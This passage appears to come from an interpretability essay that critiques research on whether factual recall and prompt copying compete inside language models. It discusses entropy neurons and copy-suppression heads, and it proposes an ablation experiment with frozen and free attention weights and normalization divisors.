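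Normalization may affect this conflict through entropy neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* reports that ablating these neurons strongly affects whether models with up to 8 billion parameters use the prompt or what they learned. A score for such shifts was in the top 1% of the control distribution. The paper concludes that entropy neurons inhibit copying, but it doesn't explain why these neurons in particular do. If the top answer changes from the false word to the true one, the final divisor can't be the only cause. A bias added after the division, or the neurons' small direct effects on the logits, would also have to contribute.

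### What the title shows

Ortu and colleagues describe competition as one of several mechanisms becoming dominant in the final prediction. Their results support competition in a loose sense. Some components favor the false word over the true one, others do the opposite, and choosing one word excludes the other. Components that contribute independently to a sum could produce all of these results.

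By the four questions about competition, copy suppression meets a stricter standard, because it selectively reduces the copying heads' effect on one word. But the reduction goes only one way, because the copying heads in layer 9 have already written their output when the suppression head, L10H7, runs. L10H7 can offset that output but can't weaken it. Copying also strengthens the suppression, whereas in mutual inhibition a strong competitor weakens its rival. I think "correction" describes this relation better than "competition".

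More importantly, the heads also suppress a true word that the model is copying, so the suppression needs no recalled fact and isn't a contest between recall and copying. The title's stricter meaning, that two mechanisms inhibit each other, remains unproven, because none of these experiments shows that stronger recall makes the model copy less or that copying prevents the model from recalling the fact.

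### An experiment that would decide the rest

The joint ablation by Ortu and colleagues gives only two of the four measurements needed for an interaction contrast, with both suppression heads present and with neither. Researchers would also need to ablate each head separately. The difference between the two words' logits would be a better measure than the share of factual answers, which starts at 4.13% and so can fall by at most 4.13 points. If ablating either head alone cut the share to 2%, for example, the two separate losses would already add up to more than that. Using the difference in logits also excludes the effect of the output softmax. Recording each word's centered logit as well would show whether the false word's logit had fallen or the true word's had risen.

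The researchers could then repeat all four measurements with the attention weights and normalization divisors either free to change or frozen at their values in the original run.

| Attention weights | Divisors | Possible sources of a contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | MLP layers, and values that a later head reads from an earlier one |
| Free | Frozen | The same, plus changes in where heads attend |
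| Frozen | Free | The same as with both frozen, plus rescaling |
| Free | Free | All of these together |

If McDougall and colleagues are right, ablating both L10H7 and L11H10 should raise the false word's logit by more than the sum of the separate effects, because ablating one head leaves the other still lowering that logit, and L11H10 lowers it more when L10H7 is ablated. Freezing L11H10's attention weights should remove most of this excess. If the excess disappears only when the divisors are frozen, rescaling is the cause.

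Running the same test on the copying and suppression heads would measure how much of the suppression depends on copying. With attention frozen, the suppression should stay at nearly full strength after the copying heads are removed, as in the example with "love". If the two groups still interact, some of the dependence must pass through the values or the MLP layers.

To test the title's stricter meaning, the researchers would need to pair the copying heads with the components that recall the fact. They could identify these components on prompts without the false statement, but should exclude subjects like "Nintendo DS Lite", which contain the answer. Suppose ablating the copying heads doesn't change what the recall components add to the true word's logit, ablating the recall components doesn't change what the copying heads add to the false word's logit, and the contrast is close to zero in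 all four conditions. Recall and copying would then affect each other only through the choice of the token. If the recall components instead add more when the copying heads are ablated, but only when attention isn't frozen, copying would be suppressing recall by changing where heads attend. An increase that appears with frozen attention but disappears when the divisors are frozen too would be ordinary rescaling, which should also affect unrelated components.
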